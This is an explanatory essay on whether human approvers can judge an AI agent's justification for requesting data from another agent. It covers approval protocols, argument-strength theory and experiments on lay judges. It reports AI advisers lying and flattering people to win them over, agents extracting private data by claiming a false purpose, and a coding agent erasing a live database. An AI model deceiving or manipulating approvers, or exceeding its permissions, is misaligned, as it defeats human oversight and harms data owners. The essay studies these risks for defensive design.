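# Human authorisation of data requests between AI agents: can the approver judge the machine's argument?

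## What an authorisation gate for data requests between AI agents is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling tools or messaging other systems, to pursue a task for someone. Some tasks involve other agents, as when a traveller's assistant deals with an airline's booking agent or a hospital's agent answers an insurer's. Often one agent in such an exchange requests data that the other holds. An authorisation gate is a point where the request waits until a person approves or refuses it.

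The requesting agent asks for the data. The holding agent has access to the data and can release them, and it keeps them on behalf of a data owner, who may be a person or an organisation. The approver is the person who decides at the gate. Often the approver is also the data owner, but in a company the approver may be an employee who looks after other people's records. The requesting agent usually gives a justification, which is its argument for why it should receive the data.

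Designers like gates because a person makes the final decision. How much protection this gives depends on how well that person can judge the justification for the request. An approver who cannot tell a sound argument from an unsound one can still approve or refuse the request, and the decision will look the same in the log as a competent one.

### One request from start to finish

For example, a traveller might ask an insurance company's agent for a policy covering a three-week trip. The traveller also uses a health-records agent, which holds documents from several clinics. The insurer's agent must price the policy and works out that the price depends on medical history, so it asks the health-records agent for every prescription from the past five years.

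The message comes with a justification, such as the following (the figures are invented for this example). Among the insurer's past customers, people whose heart medication changed at least twice in five years made emergency claims abroad 2.3 times as often as everyone else. A one-year record would miss 40% of these people, so an accurate price requires the five-year record. The traveller has no training in statistics or insurance, and cannot tell whether the difference would remain after correcting for age, or whether the insurer has any such data.

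The health-records agent's instructions put medical data behind an authorisation gate, so instead of answering at once it pauses, and a prompt appears on the traveller's phone. Depending on its design, the prompt might show only the insurer's name and the words "prescription history", or also the period, the purpose and the whole justification. The traveller can approve or refuse or, if the system allows it, ask a question or offer less data than the requesting agent asked for. If the traveller approves, the health-records agent sends the prescriptions, and the system records what was sent and who approved it.

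*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from a UT Austin computing course, describes a strict version of the steps before and after approval. The agent first prepares an exact statement of what it will do, including recipients and content, and the human approves that statement rather than a general goal. The program ties the approval to a digest of the statement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. In the sample code, an approval works once and expires after fifteen minutes. Just before acting, the program checks that the circumstances haven't changed since the human reviewed them. Afterwards it stores a receipt and checks it against what happened, since the agent's own report is not evidence. If nobody answers the request for approval, the action does not go ahead. The traveller would approve sending specific prescriptions from a specific period to a specific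 company, and a request for hospital letters a month later would need a new decision.

Such care matters more for data than for many other actions. The same slides discuss a coding agent that erased a company's live database in July 2025, where a restore recovered the records. But once a list of prescriptions has been disclosed, nobody can make it secret again. The procedure ensures that the system does what the approver agreed to, but the approver alone must judge whether agreeing is wise.

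Researchers already use exchanges like this one as test cases. In *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), a hospital's agent working from patient records must give an insurance agent verifying a claim details of the latest visit, the procedure codes and a satisfactory reason for each procedure. *ConVerse* (2025), a benchmark of conversations between agents, contains 611 attempts to extract private data by claiming a relevant purpose. In one, the outside agent asks about retirement plans, saying that knowing them "helps find properties supporting an active lifestyle". These benchmarks test whether the agent holding the data can tell a real need from an excessive request, a judgement that a gate gives to a person instead.

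### How protocols and products provide the pause

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is an open standard that lets one AI agent delegate work to another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026. More than 150 organisations supported it by August 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). A2A treats agents as opaque, so each can see the other's messages and the state of the task but not its tools, memory or plans. An agent that holds data can therefore read the justification for a request but can't inspect the reasoning behind it.

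Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has a state for paused tasks called "authorisation required". An agent that enters this state must normally explain what authorisation it needs. The agent that sent the task can then negotiate, correct or reject the request for authorisation, or find someone who can grant it. If it is working on a task for somebody else, it may pause that task too and pass the request up, so that a chain of paused tasks ends at a person.

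In the insurance case, the question goes from the health-records agent back to the insurer's agent, which wants the data, and then to the traveller. It reaches the traveller only because the traveller asked for the quote. If an employer had bought the policy, the chain would have ended with the employer, who does not own the prescriptions. The health-records agent would then have to contact the traveller directly, which the specification allows.

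A2A also does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains. Agents may not treat the pause itself as permission or assume that one approval extends to later messages in the same task. AGNTCY, which builds open infrastructure for agents, has its own approval step, which blocks a call and sends a registered device a notification showing the calling agent, the agent it is calling and the tool. AGNTCY argues that an approver needs to know both the specific action and the objective behind it. In August 2026, its approval step was not yet linked to the A2A pause.

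The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) covers requests that a server, the program offering the tool or data, makes to the user in the middle of a task. The server must send a message explaining the reason for the request. The user's software must make clear which server is making the request and let the user decline or cancel. Closing the window without choosing counts as cancelling. The specification suggests that a server might offer alternatives after a decline and prompt again later after a cancellation.

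A third mechanism, back-channel approval, comes from the OAuth family of login and permission standards and predates the current protocols for agents. In Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a service sends an approval request to an identity provider, which contacts the user on a separate device, often a smartphone. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* describes the same flow for an agent buying shares, and MuleSoft has added CIBA to its agent gateway for high-risk operations.

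*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA), by Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), leaves very little room for an argument. The standard provides for a "binding message" that lets the user match the prompt on the phone to the transaction elsewhere, and recommends keeping it relatively short and in plain characters. A sample request in the MCP Dev Summit slides *Out of Band, Just in time Auth for MCP* (2026) has the message "MCP agent needs Q3 report". The request is admirably narrow, covering one file and expiring after fifteen minutes, but the approver does not learn why the agent needs the report.

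*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), an unfinished individual draft for an internet standard, is at the other extreme. It makes the justification a defined part of the request. The agent declares in a text why it needs access, and the user sees this text when asked for consent. The user can question the agent, which must answer, submit a revised request or withdraw. Hardt recommends a limit of five rounds. The user's server logs the requests and questions when they belong to an approved mission, Hardt's term for a larger piece of work that the agent has proposed in advance.

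Hardt's draft is mainly meant for people supervising their own agents, so it would fit the insurer's request imperfectly. Still, this kind of dialogue would let the traveller ask why one year of prescriptions is not enough, and the insurer's agent might then narrow its request. The answer would still come from the agent requesting the data. The draft requires software to treat such answers as untrusted and sanitise them before display, which protects the traveller's screen from malicious content but would not remove a misleading statistic.

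### Three questions behind one button

The traveller's decision combines three questions: whether the requester is who it says it is, whether the stated purpose requires the data, and whether the owner wants to share the data even if the purpose requires it.

Software can do most of the identity checking. A file called an agent card describes each A2A agent, and the agent's provider may sign the card cryptographically. A valid signature shows that the card comes from the claimed provider and that nobody has tampered with it, but not that the provider deserves trust, a distinction both Ghumare and AGNTCY draw. The traveller does not need to understand the cryptography and only has to decide whether the company is worth dealing with.

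Need is harder to judge, and it is the only one of the three questions that involves technical argument. The answer depends on whether prescriptions predict claims, whether five years of them predict claims better than one year, and whether something less revealing would serve as well. *ConVerse* illustrates the last point by pairing some private facts with an acceptable abstraction. An agent searching for a house doesn't need to know that "Lisa's parents visit monthly from Vancouver", only that the buyer needs room for guests. The insurer's equivalent might be a yes or no on whether the traveller's heart medication has changed twice. The traveller who sees the prompt has to judge whether that would be enough to price the policy accurately, which is a question for an actuary.

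Approvers who own the data are best placed to decide whether they are willing to share it, and they need no expertise to do so. One traveller may accept the insurer's whole argument and still refuse because the list includes an antidepressant, while another may send everything to save a few pounds. An employee approving on behalf of customers has to guess what they would be willing to share. The justification still has some influence, because people weigh their privacy against a benefit they believe to be real. If the request falsely claims to need the data, they may sincerely agree to share it for a benefit that doesn't depend on it.

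### Measuring whether a gate works

Scoring a gate requires a standard for which requests the approver should refuse. A reasonable standard is that a request deserves refusal if the data owner would say no, knowing who is really asking and whether the purpose needs the data. All other requests are proper. The base rate is the share of requests that deserve refusal. The catch rate is the share of requests deserving refusal that the approver refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of proper requests that the approver refuses.

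Suppose that two approvers each handle 1,000 requests, of which 30 deserve refusal, a base rate of 3%. These numbers too are fictitious.

| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and the request deserves it | 27 | 1 |
| Approves, though the request deserves refusal | 3 | 29 |
| Refuses, though the request is proper | 3 | 29 |
| Approves, and the request is proper | 967 | 941 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 3.3% |
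| False refusal rate | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Approvers A and B both approve 97% of requests. A stops nine in ten bad requests and rarely blocks a good one. B does about as well as someone who refuses 3% of requests at random, so the requests B approves contain the same proportion of bad ones as the queue did.

The algebra shows why. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false refusal rate, then

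approval rate = 1 − [*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*].

An observer who knows only the approval rate has one equation with three unknowns, and learning the base rate would still leave two. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve the great majority of its permission prompts, but that alone doesn't show whether they decide like A, like B or somewhere in between. The catch rate is also inadequate on its own, because an approver who refuses everything scores 100% on it and makes the holding agent useless. The same reasoning applies to an automated reviewer, a model that decides in the person's place.

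An ordinary log shows the approval rate but not the other two rates, because it records what the approver decided and not what the right decision was. To measure those rates, an organisation could insert test requests with known answers or ask experts to judge a sample again afterwards. Nobody appears to have done either in a published experiment on laypeople approving argued requests between agents. The available evidence comes from closely related tasks, in which people judge an AI's argument on a question with a known answer or decide what an assistant may share about them.

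## What makes an argument strong, and how much of that a layperson can check

An argument's strength is how much it should change a person's belief in its conclusion, while its persuasiveness is how much it does change people's beliefs or decisions. The insurer's figures about heart patients might persuade a traveller even if they were invented, and an actuary with a sound case might fail to persuade because of poor writing. Letia and Groza (2013), in *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents*, note that researchers have used both standards, some calling an argument good if it justifies its claim and others if it convinces its audience.

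### Strength as a likelihood ratio

Logic is little help in measuring an argument's strength, because most everyday arguments, including the insurer's, do not prove their conclusions, yet some support them far better than others. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford instead use probability to analyse the classic fallacies. They argue that two arguments of the same form can differ in strength because of their content.

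An approver starts with some belief about whether a request is proper, reads the justification and revises that belief. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the revision:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the request is proper divided by the probability that it is not, so a 90% belief that it is proper means odds of 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this argument if the request is proper, divided by the probability of seeing it if the request is improper. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

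Suppose 90% of requests like the insurer's are proper, and a convincing text accompanies 90% of the proper requests and 80% of the improper ones. Suppose also that the approver's software can check a fact, such as whether the insurer's published rules require five years of prescriptions from every applicant, and that 95% of proper requests and 10% of improper ones pass this check. The table shows how each piece of evidence, on its own, would change the confidence of an approver who starts out 90% sure that the request is proper, and of a more suspicious one who starts at 50%. All the figures are invented.

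| What the approver learns | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 90% | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing text came with the request | 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125 | 91.0% | 52.9% |
| The request passed the factual check | 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| The request failed the factual check | 0.05 / 0.90 = 0.056 | 33.3% | 5.3% |

A convincing text barely changes an approver's judgement of a request, because improper requests come with convincing texts almost as often as proper ones do. If a language model can defend any request equally well, the two rates are equal (a likelihood ratio of 1) and the approver learns nothing from the text about whether the request is proper.

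This assumes that the people or agents behind improper requests can and do use such a writer, and that the approver has no way to test the content. If requesting agents often refused to write false justifications, or if their providers risked a fine for them, convincing texts would be rarer among improper requests and would be stronger evidence that a request is proper. The same was true when a plausible actuarial argument took an actuary several days of work. If only 30% of improper requests had convincing texts, the ratio would be 3 and the first approver's belief would rise to 96%.

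The ratio also depends on who is reading, so the same message might be good evidence for an actuary with access to the underlying data and almost none for the traveller. The actuary could check whether the insurer's 2.3-fold difference in claims remains after correcting for age, while the traveller can observe only that a convincing text arrived.

In an earlier essay, *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006), Hahn and Oaksford distinguish how convinced people end up from how much the argument changed their conviction. An approver can easily confuse the two. A traveller who was 90% sure before reading a page of statistics and 91% sure afterwards may credit the statistics for that confidence. The extreme case is a circular argument such as "God exists, because God exists", which is logically valid but convinces nobody further. "We need your prescription history because our assessment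 requires it" is nearly as circular.

Hahn and Oaksford also explain when an absence of evidence should count. Finding no toxic effects from a drug is a good reason to think it safe if the tests would have revealed them. An agent might similarly argue that its company handles medical data properly because no customer has ever complained. The traveller should give this argument some weight if customers would normally discover misuse, but hardly any otherwise.

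Hahn and Oaksford answer the objection that nobody knows these probabilities. They say the numbers need only be as precise as the problem requires, and that one can find out how precise by varying them. In the insurance example, if 70% to 90% of improper requests come with a convincing text, the approver who started at 90% ends between 90% and 92% after reading it. If 5% to 30% of improper requests pass the check, the same approver ends between 97% and 99%, so the check raises the approver's confidence more than the text does across these ranges.

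Whether to approve also depends on the stakes. After the convincing text, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of a proper request. If a refusal counts as neither gain nor loss, approving then makes sense only if the harm from a wrongful release would be less than about ten times the benefit of a proper one. After a passed check, the limit is about 85 times. A traveller who thinks the harm from misused prescriptions would be twenty times the benefit of an accurate quote should therefore refuse if she has only the text to go on, but approve after a passed check.

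### How closely people follow these standards

People can weigh evidence much as Bayes' theorem prescribes, at least in small tasks. *Rational argument, rational inference* (Hahn, Harris and Oaksford, 2013) reviews several experiments. In one experiment with 73 participants, people found the same argument more convincing when it came from a reliable source than from an unreliable one, and their prior beliefs affected their final beliefs, as they should.

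In another experiment, participants read arguments that something was a bad idea because Hitler had favoured it, on topics from transport to a smoking ban. They rated how convincing each argument was, then estimated what proportion of good policies and of bad policies Hitler had been responsible for. When combined using Bayes' theorem, those estimates predicted 92% of the variation in the ratings between topics. In a third experiment, participants saw maps on which witnesses of known reliability had marked where a body might be, and judged how likely the body was to be in a given area. The Bayesian model predicted 91% of the variance.

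These results describe groups, and an individual may do worse. The participants also had the probabilities they needed, because they supplied them themselves or could read them off a map. An approver has to guess how often improper requests come with good arguments, and the phone prompt contains nothing to help with that. If the guess is far off, the approver will go wrong even if they combine the evidence correctly.

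Formal argumentation theory, a branch of logic and computer science, offers a different standard of strength. It models a debate as a network of arguments that attack or support one another, and its rules class an argument as "justified" if, roughly, it survives the attacks on it. Rosenfeld and Kraus (2015), in *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, tested whether these rules predict the arguments people actually use and found that they predict them poorly.

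In their first experiment, 142 people read six short conversations and chose which of four arguments they would use next. In one, a couple discusses whether to buy an SUV, and one of them objects to the price. The most popular reply, chosen by 37%, was that banks offer good car loans. In the theory, this is the weakest of the four because another argument on the list, that interest rates will be high, attacks it. Across the six conversations, people chose a justified argument 67.3% of the time, and only 8% did so every time.

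Freer discussion gave worse results. Rosenfeld and Kraus analysed 64 recorded telephone conversations about the death penalty and jury trials. Fewer than 45% of the arguments speakers used were justified, about what they would have managed by choosing at random. The figure was below 50% in 72 discussions of flu vaccination, where half the available arguments were justified. A machine-learning model did better, predicting people's top three choices with 76% accuracy. It used the structure of the debate, as well as how close an argument was to the last point made and whether it supported what the speaker had already said.

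The study covers the arguments people make, and they may judge other people's arguments by different standards. It is still relevant to gates that let the approver question the requesting agent, because the approver then has to think of objections. If approvers also stay close to the last point made, the traveller may argue over whether an insurer could see three years of prescriptions instead of five, and never ask whether it should see any.

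### Judging the arguer instead of the argument

A traveller who cannot assess the argument might try to assess whoever is making it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied a version of this problem in *Experts* (2001), in which a layperson must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He calls a statement esoteric if it takes expertise to tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a layperson can find out. The traveller can check the exoteric statement that they asked for a three-week policy, but not the esoteric one that the difference in claims remains after correcting for age.

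A listener has direct justification for a conclusion when they can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. A layperson usually can't do this when the premises are esoteric. Indirect justification comes from signs that the speaker probably knows the subject. Goldman discusses five such signs: how the experts perform in argument, whether other experts agree with them, how others appraise them (including their credentials), their interests, and their track record.

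Goldman, writing about human experts, thinks it a fair sign of knowledge if one expert can answer every objection and the other cannot. Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. At an ordinary gate the insurer's agent has no opponent, so the traveller sees only the weaker sign, and a language model can reply quickly and smoothly about anything. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts even the stronger sign and expects well-prepared debaters to look better than real experts who lack debating skill. A second agent arguing against the request would at least provide a contest, but some arguments hide a flaw so well that the opponent cannot find it either. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

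Agreement among experts looks more promising, and Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show when it helps. If two experts endorse a claim, the combined likelihood ratio is the first expert's ratio multiplied by a second one: the probability that the second expert agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the probability that the second agrees if it is false. For a follower who agrees 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the second ratio is 0.80 / 0.80 = 1, so the follower's support adds no evidence, and neither would the support of a thousand similar followers.

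Suppose the insurer's agent reports that two other agents have reviewed its request and found it reasonable. If all three run on the same model and read the same text, the reviewers may well agree as often when the request is improper as when it is proper. The traveller's belief then stays at 91%. Now suppose a reviewer has separate access to the facts and, among requests that reach it with a convincing text, supports 90% of the proper ones and 30% of the improper ones. Its support would multiply the odds by 3 and raise the belief to about 97%. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's general principle that agreement without independence carries no weight, and considers one of the assumptions in the proof illegitimate. Even if Coady is right, the second ratio is 1 when agreement is equally likely for proper and improper requests. It is difficult for the traveller to find out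 how the reviewers reached their view.

Credentials for people certify that somebody has tested their knowledge. An agent could have similar ones, such as a high score on actuarial exams, and its company may hold an insurance licence. The score would show that the agent could work out what an accurate price requires, but not that it had reported the answer honestly. The licence helps establish whether the company is a real insurer.

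The requester's interests are the easiest sign to read. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The traveller can see that an insurer gains from having more data. But honest insurers gain from it too, so this interest is a reason to discount every insurer's argument and does little to help the traveller tell a proper request from an improper one.

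Goldman considers track record perhaps the best sign, because a claim that only experts can assess now may become one that anyone can check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A layperson can therefore recognise an astronomer, or a mechanic, by their successes. But Levy points out that new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, not that the old ones needed replacing. Data requests have the same problem. A traveller who receives a quote and a valid policy still does not know whether the insurer needed five years of prescriptions, and usually does not learn what happened to the records afterwards.

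Levy argues that all five signs fail when laypeople most need them, because applying them takes the expertise they were meant to replace. For instance, to judge whether experts agree independently, a layperson must know how much people in that field ought to rely on one another. Goldman's own conclusion was mixed, and others are more hopeful. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can assess which scientists to trust about global warming and whether those scientists agree. Skipper (2020), in *The Humility Heuristic*, proposes looking for advisers who admit what they don't know.

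Anderson's method needs a public body of expert opinion, which exists for the climate but not for one insurer's pricing model. It could still help the traveller find out whether the company has a licence and what consumer organisations say about the questions insurers ask. Skipper's heuristic has the same problem as judging by fluency, because a model can add modest phrases to a false justification as easily as to a true one. An admission that weakens the requester's own case would be more informative, such as the insurer's agent volunteering that one year of prescriptions would do nearly as well as five.

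Levy's pessimism also mainly concerns long public disputes with capable people on both sides. Some improper requests will be much cruder, such as one for the records of a relative who isn't travelling, and the traveller can refuse it without understanding statistics. Levy also accepts that people can use Goldman's signs to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. A traveller with a good doctor could ask the doctor whether the request seems normal. That takes longer than pressing a button, and at some gates the request will expire before the doctor answers.

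### What a justification for data has to establish

A request can be improper in several ways, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps to separate. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting it comes from. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. Changing any of these can make an appropriate flow inappropriate. For example, if a patient tells a doctor in confidence about taking antidepressants and the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information is the same but the second flow breaks the norms of medicine.

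For a request between agents, this suggests four things that a justification has to establish. The traveller can check part of each.

| The justification must establish that | The traveller can check | The traveller cannot easily check |
|---|---|---|
| the stated purpose is the true one | whether the traveller asked for a quote | whether the insurer will also use the records for something else |
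| the purpose requires these data | whether the request concerns the right person and trip | whether prescriptions predict emergency claims |
| no lesser data would do | whether the agent settles for less when asked | how much accuracy the insurer would lose with less |
| the recipient is entitled to the data | whether the company is a licensed insurer, and what terms it offers | whether the company keeps to those terms after the release |

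The insurer's statistics bear on the second row. Together with the claim that a one-year record would miss 40% of the risky customers, they also bear on part of the third. They provide no evidence about the first or the fourth. A long technical argument can leave half the case without evidence, and an approver busy with the numbers may not notice.

All four must hold, so doubts about them add up. An approver who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 66% sure of all four (0.9⁴). Some argumentation theorists follow a rule named after Theophrastus, which says that a conclusion is never weaker than the weakest link in the argument for it. Under that rule, the approver could remain 90% sure. Hahn and Oaksford note that probability theory does not guarantee this.

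The fourth requirement is separate from the second, because data can be very useful to someone who has no right to them. An employer might have flawless statistics showing that its employees' prescriptions help it predict absences more accurately, but requesting them would still violate the norms under which patients talk to doctors. Usefulness also sets no limit on what to ask for. The traveller's bank statements, shopping and location history might each improve the insurer's estimate a little, so an argument from accuracy alone would support a request for all of them.

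Letia and Groza similarly distinguish explaining an act from justifying it. Losing a job may explain why someone stole, but it does not justify the theft. In the logic they propose for software agents, a conclusion counts as merely explained if any step leading to it is merely explained. By that standard, the insurer's agent has explained why the company wants the prescriptions. To justify their release, it also needs a norm that lets an insurer have them, which better statistics won't provide. A traveller who owns the records can supply this missing step by consenting. An employee who approves requests for other people's records has to look for it in the law or in what those people agreed to.

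## How well non-experts judge an argument from a single AI

A traveller who reads one justification, written by the agent requesting the data, is much like the judge in a consultancy experiment. In consultancy, one AI tries to persuade a person who knows less about the subject that an answer is correct, whether or not it is. Researchers often use this as a baseline for debate, where a second AI defends the other answer, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Experimenters know the right answers, so they can count how often people accept a bad argument, which the operator of an ordinary approval gate can't do.

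In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants read a fixed text and gave a yes-or-no verdict, much as an approver does at a gate prompt. They had finished high school and judged an AI's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem, and they had no other way to check the answer. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct verdict.

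Participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, and those who also read an AI's justification did so 58.3% of the time. If a wrong answer stands for a request that should be refused, the published figures imply that participants would have refused about 47% of bad requests without the justification and 42% with it. They would also have refused 39% of good requests without it and 25% with it. Each group had only 25 people judging eight answers each, so the small drop in refusals of bad requests may be noise. Still, there is no sign that the justifications helped people find the wrong answers, and they mostly made people more willing to accept any answer.

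Two other experiments had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding persuasive explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that when a single AI argued about COVID-19 claims and was right half the time, people tended to become more confident whether or not they had judged the claims correctly.

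None of these people had anything private to lose. An approver can refuse a request without finding fault in the argument, so real refusals may be more common than these figures suggest. But those extra refusals would come from the approver's wishes about privacy, so they would not show that the approver had spotted a false claim.

### Advisers with good and bad records

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied what happens when people can talk to the AI repeatedly. They ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and drops it in (it falls).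 In a pretest, students got 47% of the questions right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

The participants then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had told them not to use outside sources, so they could check the adviser's claims only by asking questions and using what they already knew. The adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers assigned it an answer to defend and allowed it to lie. The participants knew only that "the advisor may not always be correct".

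The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth conversation, every adviser argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

People who are unsure may change their answer for no particular reason. The researchers estimated the chance of this as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's confidence in the original answer, from 0 to 1. The chance ranges from zero for somebody who is certain to one half for somebody with no idea. The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

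| Experiment | Original answer | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsure, half of them right | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| 2 | unsure, half of them right | no | 90% | 88% | 89% | 39% |
| 3 | confident and right | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% | 3% |
| 3 | confident and right | no | 38% | not tested | 48% | 3% |
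| 4, AI adviser | confident, half of them right | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested | 5% |
| 4, human adviser | confident, half of them right | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested | 5% |

In the last conversation of the third experiment, every adviser argued for a wrong answer against a right one that the participant held with 95% confidence on average. The 67% is therefore how often an adviser that had previously always been right persuaded participants to give up a right answer. After feedback on four wrong answers, the rate was 21%, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser persuaded 48% of participants and the helpful one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

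Feedback thus protected people against an adviser with a bad record, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one with a good record. The same could happen at a gate that shows a requester's history. An agent that had made proper requests for a year could use the trust it had earned to get an improper one approved.

An approver with no training in statistics probably resembles the participants in the second experiment more than those in the third. Participants in the second experiment were unsure of their answers and learned nothing about which answers were correct, and about nine in ten yielded to the adviser, regardless of its record. However, most approval gates show a fixed text and don't allow a conversation. In the third experiment, some participants received only a bare hint, "The correct answer is", followed by one of the options. Hints succeeded 17% of the time and conversations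 42%. Jones and colleagues did not test a written argument without a conversation, but its success rate might fall between the two.

In the fourth experiment, other participants played the adviser in some conversations. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human ones 65%, including conversations where the two sides agreed from the start. When they disagreed in the first conversation, before the adviser had any track record, the AI won 83% of the time and the humans 50%. The human advisers had no special knowledge and often had to defend an answer they had rejected themselves, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an AI would fare against a trained actuary. Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to the AI correctly identified it as an AI, so its success did not depend on passing for a person.

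Participants in these experiments earned nothing for being right, which might explain some of their carelessness. But quiz takers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) could earn a reward for being right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still lowered their accuracy when it argued for wrong answers. It was also more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to persuade. Its influence weakened over repeated interactions, whereas Jones and colleagues found no general decline among people who received no feedback.

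### When true claims have an advantage

An easily persuaded person could still be a useful approver if true arguments persuaded them much more often than false ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort this comparison. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% of the time when arguing for a falsehood.

Almost all of this advantage came from people who were confident in their original answer. According to the fitted model, participants who were 50% confident were only about 1 percentage point more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points. The gap widened because people who were right were harder to persuade the more confident they were, while confidence made much less difference for people who were wrong.

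The advantage of true claims over false ones also required a conversation. In the third experiment, participants without feedback accepted true claims in 81% of the early conversations where they disagreed with the adviser, and false claims in 48%. When they received only a hint, the rates were 25% for true claims and 32% for false ones. Questioning an adviser apparently exposes weaknesses that participants who already know something about the subject can recognise. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true claims and 63% with false ones, a gap at the edge of statistical significance.

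The traveller is unlikely to be confident about whether changes in heart medication predict emergency claims, so this advantage would give little protection there. It might help more with claims about the trip itself. Confidence is also an unreliable guide, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, although the researchers had chosen these questions to be difficult.

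Without feedback, participants rejected many of the unhelpful adviser's early arguments, but by the last conversation they trusted it as much as others trusted the helpful one. Even with feedback, they could not tell whether its false statements were honest mistakes or deliberate deception. In the first experiment, participants rated these explanations 5.7 and 5.9 respectively on a seven-point scale. The distinction matters to an approver because an honest mistake calls for a corrected request, while deception is a reason to stop dealing with the company.

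Jones and colleagues also classified the content of 3,563 conversations. AI advisers made false statements in 94% of the conversations where they defended a wrong answer, and in 7% where they defended a right one. Flattery and misleading statements were both associated with winning the participant over. Flattery in the adviser's opening message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of doing so. Appeals to authority were associated with failing to persuade the participant, but that association disappeared when the researchers analysed all the strategies together. These are correlations, and the people who checked the classification often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

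Need for cognition, a disposition to enjoy effortful thinking, was the personal trait most clearly linked to the adviser's success. The adviser's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the trait. Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more right answers at the start but were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the finding doesn't rule out that real expertise helps, but it suggests that an employee with one statistics course may be little safer as an approver than one with none.

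### Why approvers rarely find out

Feedback made more difference than any personal trait in these experiments. After each decision, participants immediately saw the right answer, from a source with no stake in the outcome. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why such good feedback is rare elsewhere. People mostly ask an AI about things they don't already know, so they have trouble noticing errors. The results of advice may come late or depend on many other things, and some questions never get a definite answer.

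The insurance request has all of these problems. If the traveller approves it and receives a valid policy, the policy doesn't show whether the insurer needed the prescriptions. If the records leak two years later, several other companies may have held copies, so the traveller could not tell which approval was the mistake.

The traveller learns even less by refusing. The insurer might raise its price, settle for one year or stop answering, and it could do any of these whether or not it was honest. The traveller might take a higher price as proof that the data were necessary, but an insurer that simply wanted the data could also charge more to punish the refusal.

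Test requests with known answers could give approvers feedback as well as measure their performance, if the organisation told them immediately how they did. The results from Jones and colleagues give some reason to expect this to help, at least against requesters that are often wrong. But their participants got feedback about an adviser they would meet again. Learning that one insurer's agent exaggerated would not tell an approver much about the next company's agent.

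### How persuasive current models are

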